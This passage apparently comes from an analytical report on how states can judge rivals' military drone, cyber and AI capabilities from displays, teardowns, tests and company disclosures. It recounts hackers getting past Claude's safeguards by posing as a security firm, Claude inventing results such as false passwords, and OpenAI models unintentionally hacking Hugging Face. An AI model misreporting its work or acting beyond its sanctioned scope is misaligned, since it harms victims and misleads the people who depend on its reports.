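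A low price can also make up for a lower score, because an attacker can afford more attempts. AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. More attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of its ten attempts, and if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. An average score therefore understates how useful such a model is to an attacker who can keep trying. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and on a real one the early failures might reveal the attacker.

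Like any user of an open-weight model, the PLA can also train a published model further on its own data. GLM-5.3 shows that post-training can improve a model considerably in two months without a new base model. If a PLA laboratory did the same in secret, it would not need a training run large enough to detect by satellite, and CAISI would still be testing the public version.

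## Weapons seen in displays, tests and combat

A government can download and test many of a rival's language models, but until it captures one of the rival's drones, it mostly sees them when the rival chooses to show them, in a parade, a promotional video or a televised test.

### How analysts examine footage

Analysts usually begin by working out where and when a video was filmed. They match ridges, roads and buildings with satellite pictures, and estimate the time of day from shadows. If a man 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow 2.7 metres long, the sun is about 34° above the horizon, since tan 34° ≈ 1.8/2.7. Near Pyongyang in late March, the sun reaches that height at about 9.40 am and 3.50 pm, and the direction of the shadow shows which time is correct.

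North Korea released a film that it said showed its largest missile, the Hwasong-17, flying successfully on 24 March 2022. Shadows in the film helped expose the claim as false, because they were those of a clear morning, while the launch that foreign governments tracked that day took place on a mostly cloudy afternoon. South Korea's defence ministry concluded that the missile launched that day was an older type, the Hwasong-15. The Hwasong-17 did exist, and it flew successfully that November.

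Analysts also look for edits. In July 2008 Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a photograph of four missiles rising together. Parts of the smoke and dust were identical, and another version showed three missiles in the air and one still on its launcher. Image generators make this check harder, because a generated picture need not contain copied patches. Analysts can look for details that change between frames, such as the number of wheels on a vehicle, but better generators make fewer such mistakes. An independent image, such as a satellite picture of scorch marks at the launch site, is much stronger evidence than a video without visible flaws.

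Analysts estimate a weapon's size by comparing it with an object of known size in the same image. If a truck's 1.2-metre wheel is 60 pixels wide and the missile above it is 1,000 pixels long, the missile is about 20 metres long (1.2 × 1,000 ÷ 60). Analysts can then work out whether the missile could hold enough fuel for its claimed range.

Comparisons like this exposed the Qaher-313, which Iran presented as a stealth fighter in February 2013. The pilot barely fitted in the cockpit, and the air intakes looked too small for a jet engine. The aircraft in the flight footage looked like a radio-controlled model. Iranian media then published a picture of the fighter above a mountain, and bloggers noticed that its angle and reflections matched a photograph of it taken on the ground. Iran later showed a modified version taxiing and put smaller pilotless aircraft of the same shape on a ship, so there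 was some kind of project behind the mock-up.

In June 2023 Iran's navy displayed a circuit board as a product of quantum processing that would help ships cope with false navigation signals. Viewers could read the name ZedBoard on it, which identified it as a development board that anyone could buy online for about $600. Such boards are programmable, so the navy may have had useful software, but the board had no quantum processor.

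Sceptics can also be wrong. In December 2011 Iranian television showed what it said was an American RQ-170 stealth drone, captured almost intact. Some American commentators thought it was a model, partly because of its colour and because banners hid its underside. President Obama then said the United States had asked for it back. In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone and found it was a copy of the RQ-170. Iran showed the real drone and the fake fighter within 14 months of each other, so its reputation was a poor guide to whether either aircraft was real.

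Genuine footage can leave out important facts. A video that cuts from a launch to an explosion may combine two flights, and a company can fly 20 drones and publish footage of only the one that hit. Viewers rarely learn whether a person or software chose the target, whether the target was moving, or whether anyone was jamming the drone.

### The Beijing parade of September 2025

On 3 September 2025 China paraded uncrewed aircraft shaped like fighters, uncrewed submarines, four-legged robots and a laser for ships. A Chinese officer had told reporters that all the equipment was in active service, but Adams said some of the weapons were still in development. The two statements conflict unless the officer was counting equipment that units were only testing.

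Many of the uncrewed systems crossed the square on trucks. Aircraft and submarines carried this way don't need engines or batteries, so spectators could not have told a good mock-up from a working weapon. By Bayes's rule, a display that a bluffer could easily stage should change an analyst's estimate only a little.

The evidence is better for the GJ-11, a stealth drone that China had also shown in 2019. Satellite pictures from around the time of the parade showed several at an air base in Tibet, and in November 2025 China's air force released film of one flying with two crewed aircraft. The GJ-11 flies, and at least one base has probably used it. These images do not show how much of the flying its software does, or how it would perform against air defences. There is less public evidence for many of the other systems. To settle those cases, analysts would need sightings at ordinary bases,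 repair contracts, film of crews training, or wreckage.

### The disputed attack in Libya

Autonomy is the hardest property to confirm, because a drone's appearance does not reveal it. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts described an attack in Libya a year earlier, in which forces allied with Turkey pursued retreating soldiers. The weapons the panel named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge.

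Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) quotes the passage that caused the stir. The panel wrote that the soldiers had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or" by autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. The "or" leaves it unclear which weapon attacked the soldiers. The second sentence describes the Kargu-2's capabilities but does not establish whether it used them that day.

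It is also unclear whether a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that one had, while Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reads the panel as implying that soldiers probably died. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

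STM's marketing had made the drone sound more capable. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that the company claimed the Kargu could distinguish targets by facial features. STM had reason to exaggerate when it was selling the drone, and to play down its autonomy once people were calling it a killer robot. UNIDIR thinks the drone could probably pick out moving objects on video, but that the panel gave too few technical details for anyone to tell whether it had chosen its own targets.

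Several kinds of evidence could have helped, though each leaves other explanations open:

| Evidence | What it makes less likely | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The drone keeps steering towards a target while defenders jam its radio | A pilot is flying it by radio | A fibre-optic cable, or a pilot who locked on to the target before the jamming |
| It has no antenna or modem and sends no signals | Radio control at any stage | A fibre-optic cable, or a route programmed before launch |
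| It carries a powerful computer | Very little, by itself | Navigation by landmarks, or video processing for a pilot |
| Investigators recover software with a list of target types | A simple preset route | A function that was switched off or did not work |

UNIDIR warns that even examining the inside of a captured weapon will not always show what it can do. A target list is the most informative find inside a captured drone, because it shows what the programmers wanted the drone to look for.

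### What captured Russian drones contained

In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published a list of parts from the V2U, a small Russian attack drone. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency as saying that the drone could find and select targets by itself. Its computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a cheap commercial module for robots, mounted on a Chinese board. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone* reports that operators could also fly the V2U by hand over a mobile connection, using a Ukrainian SIM card. At that point the parts were consistent with either control by a human pilot or an autonomous attack.

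*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that V2U drones intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, while those from October and November had no modem or other link to an operator. The drones reportedly ran YOLOv5, a freely available program that finds and labels objects in pictures. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. The missing modem is good evidence for this, because without one a pilot had no known way to control the drone.

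CSIS's evidence that the drones cooperate is weaker. They have flown in groups of six or seven, and CSIS suggests that they recognise one another by distinctive markings on their wings, but says it cannot confirm this. In its most striking example, from May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route when they met a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. CSIS interprets this as a group decision. But the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in the next two months still had modems, so human operators could have directed that attack. In 2026 TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* still found no independent confirmation of Ukraine's description of the V2U as an AI weapon.

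The most detailed public evidence concerns another drone, the Molniya. On 6 July 2026 one hit a wall near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. In a New York Times investigation, Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that operators had sent it to the petrol station and that it was to choose the exact target itself, most likely a propane tank. The evidence came in layers:

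- **Seen by journalists:** Reporters photographed the computer modules in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins.
- **Reported by Ukrainian officials:** The drones had no antennas. Their unencrypted modules held pictures of the terrain and code listing the objects to attack, including propane tanks.
- **Inferred:** The drone that killed the three people was choosing a tank when it crashed.

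Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that, according to air defence officials, about six drones had flown together without sending any radio signals. The inference is good if the officials described the code correctly, but it is narrower than the phrase "guided entirely by AI" suggests, since people chose the petrol station and the software only selected a target there.

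Ukrainian officials have sometimes read too much into the same module. In 2025 one described an upgraded Shahed, Russia's main long-range attack drone, as a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Ukraine's military intelligence wrote only of "potential AI capabilities", as UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* reports. In September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelenskyy, said it was still "a question of time" before Shaheds used AI to identify targets, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). If Beskrestnov is right, the earlier claim was either wrong or described an experiment that had not spread.

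In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported that a Russian cruise missile also contained the module, made in March 2025, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The date shows that Russia was still getting these parts three years after the West tightened its sanctions, but not what the missile used the computer for.

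Ukraine holds most of this wreckage. It wants air defences and stricter export controls, so it has reasons to make the drones sound both advanced and dependent on Western parts. It also has a reason to be accurate, because its soldiers have to stop the drones. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheeting around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, which suggests they believe what they told the reporters.

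Ukraine has been slower to disclose its experiments. A report that its drones killed Russian soldiers without human control in mid-2024 became public only in June 2026, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed. Anyone relying only on Ukrainian disclosures would therefore have thought Russia was further ahead than it was.

Wreckage can also undermine a maker's claims. The Russian company Kronshtadt advertised AI for its large Orion drone, but Ukrainian specialists found no advanced onboard computer in the ones they recovered. CSIS concludes that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with limited automation. That is probably right about the aircraft, but Kronshtadt had placed much of its AI in the operator's workstation on the ground, so it would not be in the wreckage. Kronshtadt had also promoted drone swarms since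 2021, but CSIS found no sign of them in combat.

CSIS used combat footage to help check a claim about the Lancet, another Russian attack drone. Its maker, ZALA Aero, said that Lancets had hit fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage thought the final manoeuvres looked like a human pilot's. However, a Lancet operator has described switching on an AI function that takes over in the last part of an attack. Both accounts could be true if crews use the function only on some flights.

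### Claims that companies make to their own governments

Defence ministries face the same problem with weapons they are buying. They can examine the weapons, but much of what they know comes from companies that want the contract. In early trials, engineers look for faults and often help operate the equipment. In operational tests, ordinary crews use it in realistic conditions against someone playing the enemy, and the testers count every attempt.

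The US Congress created an independent office for operational testing in 1983. By law, a contractor's employees can take part in tests of a major weapon only in jobs they would also do in war. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half. Auditors can also examine a test afterwards, as they did with the 1984 missile interception, but they may have to rely on the original testers' records.

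A customer watching a drone fly may not be able to tell whether it is flying autonomously, as a dispute over the American company Shield AI illustrates. Shield AI makes the V-BAT, a vertical-takeoff drone that costs about $1 million. In a complaint obtained by Reuters, Jacob Miller, a dismissed product manager, alleges that the company told the Greek military a V-BAT was flying autonomously while someone was piloting it by hand. He also alleges that the company falsified crash reports, according to Jeans in *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a $13 billion Silicon Valley military*. Shield AI says the claims lack merit.

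Two people told Jeans that crashes had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet within 18 months. The company did not comment on that figure, but said its customers had experienced only ten "operational mishaps" since early 2025. The two numbers are hard to compare because a fleet used for testing and training will crash more often, and Shield AI did not say how many hours its customers had flown.

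Anduril, another American defence company, has had failures in both tests and combat. More than a dozen drone boats running its software stopped during a US Navy exercise in May 2025 because they were not following instructions, and two of its Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests that November, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* reports that Ukraine's security service stopped using the Altius in 2024 because it kept losing contact under Russian jamming.

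Anduril says its drones hit many Russian targets. A spokesperson told Reuters that the failures were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests, and that failing is an intentional part of testing. In Semafor's *Anduril CEO*, Brian Schimpf blamed some of the bad publicity on competitors. The company is right that failures in development are weak evidence against a weapon, and the boats may have stopped because a safety function worked. Ukraine's decision to stop using Anduril's drones matters more, because the country badly needed drones.

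The HX-2 drone hit its target in five of 14 attempts in Ukraine. In trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya it hit nearly 100% of its targets, and most of its failures in Ukraine came from technical faults rather than Russian jamming, according to Világgazdaság's *Az ukrán fronton tesztelik a fegyvert, amire a németek várnak* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Helsing considers the Ukrainian sample too small to judge by and says lower hit rates are not unusual in combat.

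The sample is small, but it is enough to rule out bad luck as the whole explanation. If the drone had hit 90% of the time in Ukraine, and each attempt had been independent, the chance of five hits or fewer would have been about one in 800,000. Something must have been different at the front, such as the crews' experience, the conditions or a faulty batch of drones. A faulty batch would mean the attempts were not independent and later drones could do much better.

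The difference also affects the cost per hit. Germany planned to pay €267.7 million for 4,350 HX-2s with their warheads, software and support, or about €62,000 each. Each hit would cost that much if every drone hit, but about €172,000 at a rate of five hits in 14.

Ukraine's later orders of Helsing's HX-2 drone are disputed. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that Kyiv had paused them. Helsing says the report relied on an unverified internal document, according to The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*. The company also says Ukrainian units have ordered more than 1,000 additional HX-2s, according to GeekWeek's *Niemieckie drony HX-2 są do bani?*. Published contracts or delivery records would help settle the dispute, which matters because repeat orders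 from the crews who fly a drone are good evidence that it is useful.

The German procurement office did not publish the number of shots fired in the November 2026 live-fire tests of attack drones, which makes the results less informative. Even ten hits out of ten would not prove near-perfect accuracy, because a drone with a true hit rate of 74% would manage that about one time in 20. UA.News' *German attack drones pass live-fire tests* (2026) reports that further purchases, worth up to €1 billion from each of the two makers, depend on the technology being ready and on parliament's approval. These conditions give Germany some protection if the drones perform worse than expected.

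### Why military planners expect too much too soon

Inflated expectations come from military planners as well as companies. Herbert Lin argues in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) that American planners tend to overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Programmes usually begin with some encouraging result, and people are slow to change their early opinions. Planners also imagine the best case and forget how late similar projects were. Managers compete for money, so they have little reason to be frank about problems, and some believe their own optimistic accounts.

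The US Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on an electromagnetic gun that officials called revolutionary, before cancelling it in 2021. AI failures can be less obvious. Developers trained an experimental American algorithm on pictures of a single missile from an oblique angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers. Another system, trained to recognise how people walk, missed marines who somersaulted towards it or hid under cardboard boxes.

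Lin also gives examples of AI that works, such as software that predicts faults in more than 3,000 US Air Force aircraft. Satellite navigation supports the other half of the argument, because in 1977 government auditors doubted that the armed forces had shown a need for it. Lin chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how often planners are too optimistic. The advice that follows is sensible even if the pattern is weaker than Lin thinks. Programmes should have independent technical reviews from the start and get more money only after the technology has passed agreed tests.

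If planners elsewhere share this optimism, a foreign intelligence service could steal a rival's genuine internal forecast and still get an estimate that is far too hopeful. Dismissing a weapon because its first version disappoints is also risky, because its design can change quickly. Russia, for example, removed the V2U's modem within about four months.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown |
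|---|---|---|
| Display | An object of that shape exists, perhaps only as a mock-up | Whether it works, how many there are, who or what controls it |
| Controlled test | The weapon can do the task in the conditions the testers chose | How ordinary crews would do against an enemy who adapts |
| Teardown | What parts and software that copy carried | How often it works, and whether other copies are the same |
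| Sustained combat use | Units have the weapon and think it worth using | How often it hits, and how much of that is due to AI |

A display is the weakest evidence of a fielded capability, and sustained combat use is the strongest. A controlled test can measure reliability better than combat reports if the testers publish every attempt, because combat units tend to publish only their hits. If a unit launches 100 drones, hits with 30 and posts videos of those 30, viewers don't see the other 70 attempts.

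A teardown is the best way to check a drone for autonomy, but a single drone may be an experiment. Investigators need to examine several from different months, as with the V2U, to see whether a feature has become standard.

Heavy use in combat is stronger evidence that a weapon works when the weapon is expensive. CSIS reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025 and roughly 400 of the Lancet. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, and a Lancet about $50,000. At those prices, a Molniya that hit once in 100 attempts would cost $30,000 per hit, less than a Lancet that never missed. Russia could therefore have good reason to launch thousands of cheap drones even if their AI seldom worked.

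## Cyber capabilities: operations, tests and secret claims

A cyber capability consists of software, skilled people and knowledge of flaws in other people's computers. Investigators can take apart a crashed drone, but a state that uses a cyber capability well may leave them nothing to find. States also have strong reasons to hide these capabilities, because a target can repair a flaw it knows about.

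A successful cyber intrusion can look the same as inactivity. In February 2024 American agencies reported that China's Volt Typhoon hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Defenders who judged China by the intrusions they detected would have considered those networks safe for most of that time. Failures are just as hard to count, because attackers do not publish them and defenders may mistake them for the routine probing that every large network receives. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a hit rate like the HX-2's five in 14.

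All this makes bluffing low-risk. If a state claims to have hackers inside a rival's power grid, the rival can search the grid and find nothing, but it can't be sure that it looked everywhere. A state that really has access risks more by claiming it, because the search may find the access and end it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival has access to its grid. If 10% of states with access would boast about it, and 20% of states without it would, a boast lowers that chance to 33%, so the government should worry less after hearing it.

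### National rankings of cyber power

*National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022), written for Harvard's Belfer Center, ranks 30 states using public sources. It scores each state on eight objectives, including espionage, defence, destroying an enemy's infrastructure and shaping technical standards. Each state gets a capability score based on 29 indicators and an intent score based on its published strategies, its rhetoric and the cyber operations others have attributed to it. The Belfer Center describes intent as equivalent to a weight in the formula.

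The weighting tends to give higher scores to states whose attacks have been exposed. If two states each score 80 for their ability to destroy infrastructure, one with several exposed attacks might have an intent of 0.9 and a weighted score of 72, while one that has hidden its attacks might have an intent of 0.4 and a weighted score of 32. A similar effect may have helped Russia overtake Britain for third place in 2022. SecureWorld's *Top 30 National Cyber Power Index* (2022) quotes the announcement as attributing the rise to "greater demonstrations of intent and capability" in espionage, destructive attacks and domestic surveillance. Voo and colleagues warn that a state usually falls in the ranking because more public data has appeared about other states.

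The 2020 edition gave a crude attack the same score as a highly sophisticated one. Voo and colleagues accept this criticism but think public data can't fix the problem. They add that even a good measure of sophistication would not show how capable a state is, since hackers need only as much skill as each operation requires.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) relies on expert judgement instead of a formula. It assesses each state in seven categories, from doctrine to offensive capability, and places it in one of three tiers, according to Asia-Pacific Defence Reporter's *The impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine*. In 2021 it judged that China and Russia excelled at attack but were held back by weak defences, and it put North Korea in the bottom tier, according to National Technology News' *UK ‘second tier’ cyberpower*. The FBI later blamed North Korea for stealing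 about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, one of the largest thefts in history. The low tier may have been a fair summary of North Korea's whole digital economy, but it would have been a poor guide to the risk North Korea posed to Bybit.

The choice of criteria can decide the result. The Economist Intelligence Unit's *Cyber Power Index Findings and Methodology*, an older ranking of 19 large economies, put Britain, the United States, Australia, Germany and Canada at the top. It scored factors such as legal frameworks, technology infrastructure and the use of digital technology in industry, which are weak measures of hacking ability.

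Secrecy biases cyber rankings because governments gain points for publishing strategies and budgets, and careless attackers gain points for being visible. A state that hides both its plans and its operations scores lower on both. In *Military cyber capabilities*, the IISS acknowledges that the available information limits its comparison of military cyber forces to a few indicators. The rankings also predate AI models that can find and exploit software flaws, so they are a better guide to what a state has invested in than to what it could break into.

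### Evidence from real intrusions

Forensic investigators start with the victim's computers. They recover the attackers' software, trace the servers that controlled it, and look for code, addresses or working habits that match earlier cases. A good investigation is stronger evidence of a fielded capability than any index, because it shows what the attackers did against a real organisation and its defences.

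The code used in a cyberattack can be weak evidence of who the attackers were. In February 2018 an attack disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The malicious software contained a fragment that matched North Korean work, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the fragment did not fit the rest of the code and that someone had planted it. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. An analyst who relied only on the match would have overrated North Korea's capabilities and missed a Russian operation.

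Counts of reported intrusions also mislead because they miss more of the intrusions by states that are better at hiding. If one state carries out 100 intrusions and defenders detect 40% of them, it appears in 40 reports. If a second state carries out 200 and defenders detect 10%, it appears in only 20 and looks half as active as the first, although it is twice as active.

Officials often see more than they publish. In April 2026 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described an "eye-watering level of sophistication" in the operations of China's intelligence and military agencies, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Under Increasing Cyber Attack Threat*. Horne is well placed to judge because his agency handles about four nationally significant incidents a week, but other analysts cannot test so general a description.

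It is also hard to tell from forensic evidence whether attackers used AI. A victim's records may show a rapid series of commands, which could have come from an AI agent or an ordinary script. The company that runs the AI model has much better evidence, because it can read the attackers' instructions and the model's replies.

### What AI companies report about misuse

Anthropic published the best-known case in November 2025. The company said that two months earlier it had detected hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It linked them with high confidence to the Chinese state. The hackers had got the model to help by telling it that it was working for a security firm on a legitimate test. By the company's account, Claude did 80–90% of the work, people intervened at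 only four to six important points in each campaign, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

The evidence came from the company's own account records, which outsiders could not see. The report named no victims and did not explain how the company had traced the attackers to the Chinese state. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, and others complained that it left out indicators of compromise, the server addresses and file fingerprints that defenders use to check their own networks for the attackers. Without them, other security companies could not do their routine search of their own data for the group, as they would after a forensic report.

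Outsiders could not check small details either. Anthropic first wrote that the model had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The 80–90% figure depends on what counts as work. A person who chooses the target makes one decision, while the model may run hundreds of scans, so the model's share can be very high even when the person's contribution matters most.

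Anthropic had reasons to make the case sound impressive, since it sells powerful models and promotes itself as guarding them carefully. But it admitted that attackers had got past its safeguards, and that Claude had exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work. A company inventing a story for publicity would probably have left that out. The report is good evidence that someone used Claude for large-scale hacking, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese state was responsible.

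It also can't show how good Chinese state hackers are with AI in general. Anthropic sees only people who use its models, and the more careful hackers may run open-weight models on their own computers, where no company is watching.

### Controlled tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Controlled tests avoid many of these problems because the testers see every attempt, including the failures. The most closely examined model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic said in the announcement that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and instead offered it to selected organisations to secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

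The UK's AISI tested Mythos on its practice networks. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The networks were also small, with weak security and no active defenders.

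Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two abilities that Anthropic had claimed together. An attacker must find a flaw, which is a mistake in the software, and then exploit it, which means using it to make the software do something its owner does not want.

Most benchmarks test exploitation by giving the model a description of a known flaw and measuring how far it gets. In one benchmark of 1,507 past flaws, the model must make a program crash, and the attempt counts only if the repaired version does not crash. This prevents the model from getting credit for triggering a different flaw.

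Epoch AI combined about 15 such benchmarks into a single index and fitted a straight line to the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos scored well above the line, at a level the trend would have reached about seven months later, in November 2026. The 90% range is three to 13 months, so even the low estimate puts Mythos ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead of the trend.

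GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several tests, as some sceptics had pointed out. But some of those results came from an early version of Mythos that Anthropic had never released, and other tests were too easy to separate the two models. The gap became clear only when testers used the released version and harder benchmarks.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free use through Project Glasswing, so defenders were searching much harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. To separate the effect of a better model from that of more searching, testers would need to give an old model and a new one equal budgets and the same software.

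The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provide something close to that comparison. They had already searched their code with several AI tools, and Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools. Curl is a single, exceptionally well-checked program, so this result can't show what Mythos would find in neglected software. The company AISLE also reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier when someone has pointed the model to the right code.

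The Washington think tank IAPS disagrees with Epoch AI's division. Its *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls the discovery of unknown flaws the model's most significant advance. Early users also disagree about its reliability. Epoch AI thinks the model's skill at exploitation helps it weed out false alarms, but the security company XBOW found it less powerful at validating exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Palo Alto Networks, which also used two other models, had a false-alarm rate of about 30% until it gave the models more information about its products.

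A foreign government that dismissed the April announcement as marketing would have seriously underestimated the ability to exploit flaws, though the evidence does not support everything the announcement claimed about finding them.

The lack of defenders on practice networks is also a weaker objection than it was. In July 2026 OpenAI models unintentionally hacked a real company, Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach. One accident is not enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that AI models can hack real systems as well as practice networks.

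### A code-breaking claim without its proof

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography uses hard mathematical problems to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. The companies did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses or exactly when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

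The companies had told the US government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, and urged agencies that handle national security to upgrade. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA added, in a joint statement with two other US bodies, that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, whose services carry a large share of web traffic, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and could not give all the details.

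Britain's NCSC, which the United States had briefed, went slightly further. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, said the discovery was new and "valid" and related to algorithms in current use, but gave no specifics, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. His statement confirms the claim only if the NCSC's mathematicians worked through the attack themselves, rather than just hearing the American conclusions.

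The secrecy had already caused confusion. In late November rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, a cipher that protects much online banking, and Elon Musk wrote that he had heard this from several people. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency began a review. Many people expected a paper that Anthropic published on 30 November to contain the proof, but it covered theoretical quantum attacks on newer ciphers, not RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, who used to lead the NCSC, blamed the AI companies' silence and called the episode "a clown show".

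A rival government, such as China's, can still conclude from the December statement that the weaknesses are very probably real. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, and both moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NSA is also asking the agencies that guard American secrets to do expensive work. Bluffers could imitate these steps, but doing so would be expensive and would involve a growing number of insiders who could expose them. The New York Times also reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond to questions about this.

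Beijing can also narrow down where the weaknesses are. The post-quantum standards are excluded, which points to older ciphers. Gongora recounts in *Digital security* that when someone asked Prince what was affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography". Prince may have been giving cautious advice rather than describing the discovery, and the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048. But Chinese mathematicians now know that there is something to find, which makes a long search easier to justify.

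Readers cannot tell from the statement how serious the weaknesses are. Suppose the best known attack on a cipher takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and a computer can do 10¹⁸ steps a second. A new method that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be 268 million times faster and a major discovery, but it would still need about 40,000 years. One that takes 2⁸⁰ steps would need two weeks. Both would be new, valid weaknesses in an algorithm in current use. By contrast, a Chinese team that claimed in 2022 to have found a quantum shortcut for breaking RSA published its method, so others could examine it.

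Beijing also can't tell whether American intelligence agencies are using the discovery. It might suspect a trick to push everyone towards new encryption standards that the NSA can secretly break. The NSA gave some grounds for that suspicion in the 2000s, when it promoted a random-number generator that most cryptographers now believe contained a back door. But the United States is moving its own secrets to the new standards, and China could choose different post-quantum ciphers if it distrusted the American ones.

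Beijing has to replace its older ciphers before quantum computers arrive, so the uncertainty hardly changes what it should do about new messages, but it can't protect messages that others have already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are storing encrypted American data to read later, and Beijing has to assume that the United States does the same with Chinese data.

### How to prove a secret capability

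The simplest way to prove a capability is to publish the method. Anthropic did this in July 2026 for two earlier discoveries. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a common cipher. Neither put any system in use at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it forges signatures on a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is harder to check because the attack, though faster, still requires too much computation for anyone to complete.

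A claimant who wants to keep the method secret has four main options:

| Method | What it could prove | What it would leave unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed commitment | The claimant had a certain text by a certain date | Whether the text is correct |
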